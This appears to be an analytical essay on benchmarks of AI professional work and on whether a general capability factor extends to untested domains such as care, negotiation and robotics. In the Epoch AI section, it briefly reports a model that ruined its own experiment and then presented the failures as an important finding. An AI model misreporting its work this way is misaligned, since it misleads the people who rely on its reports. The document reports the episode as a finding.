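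Work samples may have a larger advantage with AI than with people. A designer who does well on a mental ability test can almost certainly save a file that opens, but nobody can assume the same of an AI that does well on one.

### Choosing the work

Three recent benchmarks sample work in different ways. To build OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. A language model labelled each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own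 work. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a price list and a client's request.

OpenAI's 220 published tasks cover 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the government database, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks the researchers counted. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers.

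The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses whole projects that freelancers had already finished. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, along with the client's brief and any files needed for the work. They excluded projects that involved physical work, teamwork or contact with the client. The final set has 240 projects, such as designing a ring, drawing a floor plan and animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took a professional 29 hours, though half took less than 12. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects lean towards design, video and audio because judges have to be able to inspect the results in a web browser.

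Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, think that test makers should also ask workers what they want AI to do. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3 and ranked those by total wages, so pay still influenced the choice. The benchmark has 130 tasks in 35 occupations. Reporters, for example, most wanted to hand over checking sources, so in JobBench a system must compare several years of water-quality records with official limits and identify the communities at risk. In GDPval's comparable task, the system receives a packet of sources and must write a finished article.

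These tests would set different standards for a "general" system. GDPval would require it to match experts at desk work across the main sectors of the economy. The RLI would require it to take on a freelancer's commission and deliver something the client would pay for. JobBench would require it to relieve people in many occupations of the duties they least want to do, which it could do without replacing any of them.

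### Judging the work

In GDPval, an expert in the occupation sees the request and ranks two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Each comparison takes over an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work as good as the human's or better. The blinding isn't perfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

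For the RLI, three judges compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because they rejected nearly all the work. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time. Readers can trust the finding that most of the work was unacceptable, but not small differences between models.

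In JobBench, an AI judge marks each task against a checklist, with an average of about 36 yes-or-no checks per task. The checks form chains, and a system gets credit for a chain only if it passes every check in it. If a chain has five checks and a system passes each one 85% of the time, independently, it earns credit only 44% of the time. Low scores on JobBench therefore partly reflect strict marking. But Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which various AI systems had collectively earned credit for more than 90% of the chains, so the benchmark excludes work that none of those systems could do.

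### The same models on different work

When GDPval came out in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in 2026. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include several tests of professional work but not GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which rates models against one another. Although GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, it rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that version, so it would win about 44% of their direct comparisons (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5 on the same version, although Fable is the more expensive model.

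The best system at the RLI's launch completed 2.5% of projects to the required standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in 2026, less than eight months after the launch, that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 of 240 projects). Some of this improvement came from giving the systems more time and better tools. The early systems had an hour per project and little of the right software, according to Brand and Burnham, whereas the later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI system to criticize their drafts.

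When JobBench was released, the best score on the harder half of its tasks was 45.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. The published results predate the leading models of late 2026.

A few older models have results on more than one test. The RLI figures below come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The JobBench figures are for the harder tasks, and all models used the same surrounding software.

| Model | GDPval | JobBench | RLI |
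|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 22.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 29.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 30.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 matched professionals on about seven tasks in ten on GDPval but only one project in forty on the RLI. It appears much better than GPT-5 on GDPval and JobBench, but on the RLI it succeeded on only two more projects out of 240. Different settings explain some of these gaps, but probably not most. RLI projects require videos, drawings and 3D models, which these systems were bad at producing. In the first round of RLI tests, nearly 18% of the AI systems' work had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and one system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

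The ranking of the models changes less between the RLI and JobBench than their scores do. Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of GPT-5.2 on the RLI and behind it on JobBench, but the RLI lead is only three projects. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.8, though five models are too few to support a firm conclusion. Someone choosing a model could therefore use either test as a rough guide, but the scores would lead to very different conclusions about whether AI can do most remote work.

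### Bringing job analysis to AI tests

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, want test makers to publish a one-page record of what they sampled. The record states which work activity a task represents, under what conditions the system does it, what the system must hand over to the next person, and which parts of that output count toward the score. To provide a shared vocabulary, they sorted 12,464 government task descriptions into 18 activities, including analysis, inspection, teaching and emergency response.

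The record is most useful for comparing what a task requires with what its tests check. In one task from APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark, a system must write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place and format. Hua and colleagues wrote one script that uploaded invented users, one that uploaded only the first user, and one that scrambled the email addresses. All three passed, but adding one check that compared the uploaded list with the original caught them. They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 of the tasks, a system could get some of the data wrong and still pass.

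Supporters of this view don't treat everything a test leaves out as a fault. One GDPval task asks for a tool to assess the risk of giving grants to applicants. In a real office, someone would have to approve the tool and file a record of the decision, but neither the task nor GDPval's general claims mention this. The score is still valid, as long as nobody takes it as proof that a model can manage grants.

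This improves on labelling a benchmark "finance" or "law", but it's only part of a job analysis. The number of task descriptions under each activity doesn't show how much time people spend on it. Hua and colleagues also left out occupations that need little preparation, which include many jobs in cleaning and personal care. Even a complete record wouldn't show that scores predict usefulness in a workplace. The GDPval, RLI and JobBench papers don't report a correlation between the two either, so AI work samples still lack the kind of criterion evidence that employment psychologists have been collecting and revising for decades.

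### Work that wages don't count

An occupation's total pay is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. One million workers who earn $120,000 therefore count as much as three million who earn $40,000. If a system can do 80% of the better-paid group's tasks and 20% of the other group's, its score is 50% when weighted by total pay but 35% when weighted by the number of workers.

A test based on wages leaves out unpaid work, such as a parent's care for a sick child. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, and that women do about three quarters of it.

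Supporters can reply that pay is just one way to weight the sample. They could instead use hours from time-use surveys, or ask people what help they want, as Li and colleagues did. Pay is on public record, though, which makes it harder for a developer to choose weights that favor its own model.

This reply works for the weights but not for the restriction to digital work, which probably excludes more care than weighting by wages does. GDPval includes registered nurses, but their tasks must produce something like a document, and communication between people is outside its scope. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the test has no tasks that involve caring for a frightened patient.

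### More than a list of tasks

A job also involves working out what needs doing, and GDPval's prompts already specify most of this. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Mistakes also differ in how much they matter. When experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had been judged worse than a human's, they called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning that using it could, for example, give a patient the wrong diagnosis. In a success rate, such a failure counts the same as a dull slide, although an employer would consider it worse.

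The natural response is to sample larger pieces of work. The RLI uses whole projects, JobBench supplies files that sometimes contradict each other, and Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. But freelance projects are unusually easy to separate from their context, because a client has already prepared the work for an outsider. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system with a perfect RLI score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work the RLI excludes, such as tutoring and managing a team. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on GDPval and the RLI to mean that AI is a useful assistant for separate tasks rather than a replacement for an employee, and that conclusion seems to be the most either test can support at present.

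### When AI does part of the job

Using AI for a task adds work as well as removing it. Suppose an expert lets a model try once, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time needed to check its work, w is the model's success rate, and H is the expert's own time for the task. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, but with a success rate of 39% it made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. A model saves time under this arrangement only if w is greater than about R/H, or 27%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. Even a model that never failed would make the process only about 3.7 times as fast, and the expert would then spend all her time checking.

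Wang and colleagues found something similar when they recorded 48 people doing 16 computer tasks. People who used AI to help with steps in their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who handed the work over to AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and repair the results. The study is small, and its tools date from 2025, so the percentages will have changed, but the formula predicts the extra checking.

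A test built from today's tasks may go out of date as people adopt AI, because it will contain many reports to write and few AI-written reports to check. Employment psychologists repeat a job analysis when a job changes, and AI test makers could do the same.

Mazeika and colleagues reply more ambitiously that a system that could do all of today's remote work, without narrow training for the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. They contrast such a system with electronic calculators, which took over the work of human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people moved on to. They may well be right, but they infer a general ability that carries over to other tasks from success on one set of tasks, which is the kind of inference that work samples were meant to avoid.

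## Does the general factor hold outside the usual tests?

People who rely on a single index, and some who test AI on samples of work, assume that AI models have a general ability that extends beyond the tests in use. Few people dispute that scores on different benchmarks are correlated, but there is disagreement about the cause, and different causes lead to different predictions about untested tasks.

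### Correlations without a common cause

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern doesn't require a general ability. He generated scores for imaginary tests by throwing dice. Some throws counted towards several tests, but none counted towards all of them. The correlations between the tests still fell into nearly the same order that Spearman had taken as a sign of g.

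To illustrate a later version of Thomson's argument, suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random half of them. Two tests then share about 250 of the 500 abilities each uses, so their scores correlate at 250/500, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance, although on average only about one of the 1,000 abilities contributes to all ten.

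More generally, if test i uses a share p_i of the abilities and test j uses a share p_j, their correlation is on average

r_ij = √p_i × √p_j.

This is Spearman's product rule with √p_i in place of the loading a_i, so a table of correlations that fits one model fits the other equally well. In 2009 David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn argued that Thomson's model was still as viable as Spearman's.

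Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", the first component of a set of scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes the scores. Thomson accepted psychometric g but doubted psychological g. The distinction hardly matters for summarizing scores, but it matters to someone who trains a model on mathematics and expects it to become better at nursing. If one capacity causes every score, raising it improves everything, including nursing. On Thomson's account, the training helps with nursing only if nursing uses the small abilities that the training strengthened.

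### Later and larger models

Krakauer measured how much of the agreement between AI benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, and the first component explained 90% of the variance in those benchmarks.

He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model fell above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. With that trend removed, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%. All ten correlations were still positive. So improvement over time makes the general factor look stronger but doesn't fully account for it,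 at least among these five tests.

Size is a similar problem. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.85 with the number of parameters in the model. By the usual formula for holding a third quantity constant, the correlation among models of equal size would be

(0.8 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that ordinary factor analysis makes this mistake with language models because it leaves out size, so the capability it finds is largely a stand-in for the parameter count. Researchers who study scaling laws predict performance from a model's size but ignore errors in the benchmarks. Kearns combines the two methods in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences a few underlying capabilities, and those capabilities influence the benchmark scores, with some error. When fitted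 to results from a public leaderboard of open models, this model no longer needed the dominant factor that had tracked size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law method.

A supporter of the general factor can reply that size is part of what makes a model generally able, so removing it discards real evidence. This is a good reply when the question is whether the next, larger model will be better at most things, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models of about the same size and age.

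### Four tests, then eight

Neither correction provides any information about tasks the benchmarks leave out. Suppose a researcher has four tests, and every pair correlates at 0.8. The first component explains (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4, or 85%, of the variance, which looks like strong evidence of a general ability. The researcher then adds four tests from a domain the first set omitted. These also correlate with one another at 0.8, and each correlates with each of the original tests at c.

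The eight tests have two large components. One is the total of all eight, and it explains (3.4 + 4c)/8 of the variance. The other is the difference between the two sets, and it explains (3.4 − 4c)/8. The result depends entirely on c:

| Correlation between old and new tests (c) | First component | Second component | Correlation between the two sets' totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.5% | 32.5% | 0.24 |
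| 0.7 | 77.5% | 7.5% | 0.82 |

If c is 0.7, a model one standard deviation above average on the old tests should be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the new ones, and the choice of domain matters little. If c is 0.2, the same model should be only about 0.2 above average, so its old score is nearly useless for predicting its new one. Results on the first four tests look the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell which value of c is right by adding forty more tests from the original domain or running a stricter statistical check on the first four.

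Epoch AI's categories of benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.68, which is close to the favourable case, but most of those benchmarks have answer keys. The way people choose benchmarks may also raise the figure. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that test makers design benchmarks to separate current models from slightly better ones. A test on which newer models did no better than older ones would probably attract little interest, and few developers would report it. If so, the tests that stay in use would correlate more strongly with each other than a random sample of tasks would.

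### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer divided models into four groups by release date and analysed each group's scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval separately. The first component explained 79% of the variance among models released before March 2023 and 92% over the following year, when most developers were simply building bigger models. It then fell to 80% in mid-2024 and to 64% among models released from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. He thinks developers had begun to specialize, so their models no longer improved in the same way.

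He warns that the last group has only four models, too few for a statistical test. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. A figure of 64% is therefore no evidence that a general factor had weakened in that group, or that there was one.

The fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight models in the earlier group and seven in the later one, which is a little better. But the earlier group ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model with complete results, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Such large differences in general ability raise correlations. Some of the tests were also close to saturation by 2024, which lowers correlations. Specialization may well have contributed to the fall, but these scores can't separate its effect from the other two.

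Krakauer also used parallel analysis to look for a second factor, and found none in any group big enough to test.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and looked at what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated, as were GSM8K and HumanEval, while most other pairs now had negative correlations. He takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the subtraction itself is a simpler explanation. The five tests have almost equal weights in the general factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average, and each model's remainders have to add up to about zero. This makes the average correlation between tests about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two clusters may be real, but the negative correlations don't show such a trade-off.

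### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a possible second factor in a broader set of tests. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on every benchmark, compared with the 90% Krakauer found using five benchmarks. A lower share is expected from a more varied set, but the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

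The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. It gave high positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

Epoch AI uses this to contrast two explanations of the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and a developer has to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers can afford to train for all of them. This resembles Thomson's argument, except that scores correlate because developers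 fund training across many abilities, not because the tests draw on overlapping ones.

The two worlds produce nearly the same table of scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But a second component of borderline size fits Spearman's theory too. Claudiness also may not have lasted. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual work, on which these Claude models were supposed to be weak, yet the Center for AI Safety reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the index's projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%.

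### Creativity as an omitted domain

The usual indices include few creative tasks, so creative work is a good place to look for the missing correlation c. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 text-based datasets from published research, which they sorted into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. Their factor analysis of the six domain scores found one factor, which they call C, explaining 81.5% of the variance.

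That figure overstates how closely individual creative tasks are related. Each domain score is an average over about 11 datasets, and averaging removes most of what is specific to each one. The battery formula that applied to Spearman's tests implies that domain scores would show this pattern even if single datasets correlated with one another at only about 0.24. A model that writes good stories on average is therefore likely to write good humour on average, but its result on one story task may be a poor guide to its result on one joke task.

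The relation between C and the usual tests matters more here. The overall creativity score correlated at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro across 57 models, and at 0.55 across 82 models with a reasoning test made of letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets. Both correlations fall between the two cases in the eight-test example, with 0.62 closer to the favourable one. Measurement error lowers such correlations, so the true ones are probably somewhat higher. Still, MMLU-Pro scores account for only about 38% of the variation in creativity scores (0.62²).

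Beaty and colleagues conclude that creativity is related to general intelligence but separable from it. The correlations support this conclusion, and so does an experiment on a smaller set of tasks that people had also done. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their scores by 1.4 standard deviations of the change across models, while switching on extended reasoning in ten other models raised scores by only 0.34. But the scores measured how novel and varied the answers were, so an instruction to be creative was always likely to help more than extra reasoning.

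Tests of creativity are still fairly similar to the usual tests. All the tasks use text, and AI models judge 24 of the benchmarks. Writing a good short story also doesn't require a model to recognize when the person it is interacting with is upset.

### Does training in mathematics carry over?

Training experiments can give better evidence about cause, because researchers can change one ability and see whether others change too. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models whose developers had trained them further to reason. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not improved similarly at other tasks, such as answering science questions, planning or following instructions.

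These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost existing abilities, while those trained by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers, improved on many tasks outside mathematics. Training on the same subject can therefore produce general or narrow gains, depending on the method, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematical skill is the same thing as general ability. The gains outside mathematics also refute the strictest contingent view, that mathematics training would help with nothing else.

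Another 2025 study, by Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, trained models with reinforcement learning in six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables improved much less unless the researchers trained the model on those tasks directly. The researchers' explanation was that models' initial training includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so a little further training in anything similar can bring those abilities out.

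These experiments give moderate support for treating a mathematics score as evidence about code or science, but almost none for treating it as evidence about nursing or negotiation. Huan and Cheng both had to measure transfer with tasks that are easy to mark, so they could detect it only among domains that already have answer keys. The models they tested were also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

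The leading models' scores show a similar limit, though they can't isolate its cause. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both models are very good at both subjects, as a general factor would predict, but they rank in a different order in each.

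### Close contests at the top

Changes to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can easily alter the order of two leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra within two days of each other in September 2026. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that most comparisons gave Fable a lead of 66 to 61 based on an outdated version of the index, while the models tied at 53 on the version then current. Improvado, a marketing software company, also reported the tie, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* had Fable ahead on Artificial Analysis's two main indices. Astra's score rose to 57 on the next version of the index, in October.

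A model can lose its lead when the tests change even if there is a strong general factor. Suppose two versions of an index correlate at 0.96 across all models, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 15 points. The gap between any two models would still typically change by about 6 points from one version to the other, which is enough to erase a 5-point lead but matters little when the lead is 40 points.

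Epoch AI's tests on its own work may show a larger discrepancy. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. According to Epoch AI, each model had a workspace, a Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task. Staff marked the work against the standards they apply to one another.

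*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of those standards on average. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The average leaves out some of the models' successes, because the researchers had dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable could already do.

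This first round agreed with Epoch AI's index, on which the two models were only three points apart, but the next round did not. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index by November, and GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly level with it. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found Fable 17 points ahead on Epoch's own tasks, and neither model reached the standard expected of an employee on any of them.

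This is the clearest case of the index failing to predict a difference in useful work, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its standard error is about 7.5 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points.

Another test of professional work ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 domains where it expects advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law, biology and trading. It deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. So people who agree that tests should consist of real work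 can still disagree about which model is best if they sample different work.

### Famous proofs and unfinished reports

In the same autumn, AI made major advances in mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had helped solve long-open problems. In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and in November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also found with AI. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't produce a research report that Epoch AI would accept from its staff.

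A general factor concerns only how models rank against each other. The model that is best at proofs could also be the best at research reports and still write unacceptable ones. The contrast between the two tasks therefore doesn't show that mathematical ability in AI is unrelated to general ability.

The comparison is also uneven. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and publish the one proof that works, and a proof-checking program can confirm it. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt, averaged the results, and needed people to judge them. Some of the difference therefore comes from how easy the work is to check.

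The proofs do show that an inference that is natural and usually safe with people fails with AI. An employer who met someone capable of settling a famous conjecture would assume that this person could notice when a word limit had ruined an experiment, but would have to test whether an AI could.

### A test that could settle the matter

A better test would start with domains that the usual tests omit, such as teaching a struggling pupil, negotiating, and calming a frightened patient. Researchers could choose several in advance and write new private tasks for each. People who know the work would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. At least two judges would have to mark each result, so that the researchers could estimate the errors in the marks and correct for them as Spearman did.

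They would then give the tasks to about 30 models of similar age and size and compare the results with the models' scores on the usual tests. Thirty models would be enough to distinguish the two cases in the eight-test example. If the observed correlation were 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.85, which excludes 0.2. A high correlation would mean that the usual tests are a fair guide to the omitted domains, whatever the reason. A low one would mean that people who call a model generally capable based on those tests are guessing about much of what "general" covers.

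A high correlation wouldn't show whether the general factor reflects a deep general ability or is contingent on what developers choose to train for. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual benchmark correlates with the general component, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. To settle the question, researchers would need an experiment in which they control the training. They could take copies of one model, train some on mathematics and others for equally long on something unrelated, and test all of them on the new tasks. If the mathematics copies became better at calming patients, that would be good evidence for a deep general ability. If they improved only at science and code, Thomson's explanation would fit better, and developers would have to train for the other domains separately. The large AI companies have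 the models and computing power to run this experiment.

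## What the usual tests leave out, and whether it matters

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to identify which domains benchmarks omit. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, they compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with 1,016 occupations in the American labour market. They included only agent benchmarks, in which a model works step by step in an environment such as a web browser, and only those with some tasks that resemble real work. Exam-style tests such as MMLU therefore can't explain the imbalance they found.

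### Two maps of the gaps

Wang and colleagues built two catalogues from the government's O\*NET database. One sorts work into 23 job families, such as management or law, and then into occupations and tasks. The other sorts it into 41 activities that recur across jobs, such as "getting information". GPT-5 read each benchmark task and picked every category that applied. Large benchmarks often contain many similar tasks, so the researchers drew tasks from them in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost no new categories. This left 10,288 tasks.

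People checked a sample of GPT-5's choices. The main text describes two annotators and 90 examples, with 90.9% agreement on job families and 89.3% on activities. The appendix describes three graduate students and 20 examples from each benchmark, with 92% agreement on job families and 93% on activities. Agreement was about 90% in both accounts, but people were grading GPT-5's answers rather than sorting the tasks from scratch, so they may have accepted some answers just because they seemed plausible.

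Most of the tasks fell into the "computer and mathematical" family, which in practice meant programming. By the researchers' count, that family employs 7.6% of American workers. Some other families do most of their work on computers but hardly appear in the benchmarks:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of mapped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
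| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column gives shares of 19,179 mapped examples, so law has only about 60. Labelling errors are unlikely to change the overall pattern. If one in every hundred of the examples labelled as something else really belonged to management, management's share would rise from 1.4% to about 2.4%.

Benchmarks also cover work activities unevenly, concentrating on getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues stress how little of American employment these two represent (3.1% and 2.4%, weighted by how much each activity matters in each job). That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because any two of the 41 activities would account for about 5% on average. Their more important finding is that benchmarks pay very little attention to interacting with other people, which is part of nearly every job. They attribute this to benchmark builders' preference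 for tasks that are easy to state and check.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, mapped a different set of tests onto the same 41 activities. Hudson works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and wanted to know which models suit which parts of a bank. More than 300 of the 452 benchmarks with published scores involved processing information, while 17 activities, including negotiating, coaching, staffing and operating vehicles, had no benchmark.

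"No benchmark" here means none in LLM Stats, the online catalogue that Hudson used. Tests of negotiation do exist, such as Sotopia, one of the 43 benchmarks in the other study, in which models act out social situations. But a test that isn't in a catalogue of published scores probably has little influence on what people believe about AI.

Some of the 24 activities with benchmarks have ones that don't really test the activity. Hudson lists 21 benchmarks for "assisting and caring for others". Nine are versions of MMLU, one tests translation, and another, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons. HealthBench comes closer, but it grades answers to health questions, and a model can answer those correctly without being good at looking after a sick child.

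### Dealing with people

In one task from Tau-Bench, the best-known test of customer service, a customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle and has some conditions about times and price. The model has to talk to the customer, look things up and follow the airline's rules. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the model succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the model's replies contain certain required text.

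Tau-Bench uses a second language model to play the customer, because hiring people for every attempt by every model is slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving the same 165 tasks to 451 people, who dealt with the same AI agent. The study also had 31 models play the customer and scored how closely each one resembled the people. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

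The simulated customers were unusually cooperative, gave all their details at the start, and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who recites a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent no longer has to work out what information it needs, but its score stays the same.

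Zhou and colleagues also learned little from the automatic score about what the real people thought of the service, such as whether it was efficient or whether they would use it again. Their participants were paid to play a role, and someone actually stranded at an airport would be harder to please.

### Physical work

Most adults can easily move a dish from the table to the dishwasher. Testing a robot on this task is laborious because someone has to reset the kitchen after each attempt and replace whatever breaks. A simulation avoids this work, and a program can check whether the dish is in the rack.

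Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Language models control a simulated humanoid with two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model attempts ten tasks, each in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41.

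The total doesn't show how much the results varied by task. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts.

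One of the most careful tests on real robots is Ember-0, from the robotics company XDOF. According to the Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each, and people label the failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time.

Results like these depend on how the model is connected to the robot. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already able to move the robot. A robot score therefore measures the model and the controller together, much as an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness.

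### Learning over weeks

A new assistant in an accounts department learns during the first month which suppliers send wrong invoices, which mistakes the manager will overlook, and whom to ask about the rest. A benchmark for this kind of learning would need weeks of realistic work and colleagues who correct every model in the same way. A newer model might have replaced the one tested before the results were ready. DeepMind's researchers included learning among the faculties that most lacked good tests.

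Apart from Epoch AI's board game, the humanoid test is the closest available. Before scoring begins, each model practises a task in five scenes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then starts each of the ten scored scenes afresh with a copy of those files. This design is good because the model must decide what is worth remembering. To isolate the effect of learning, a tester would compare the model with a copy that had no notes. But five practice rounds with a dishwasher are very different from a month in an office, where lessons come without warning and some of them are wrong.

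### Unclear goals

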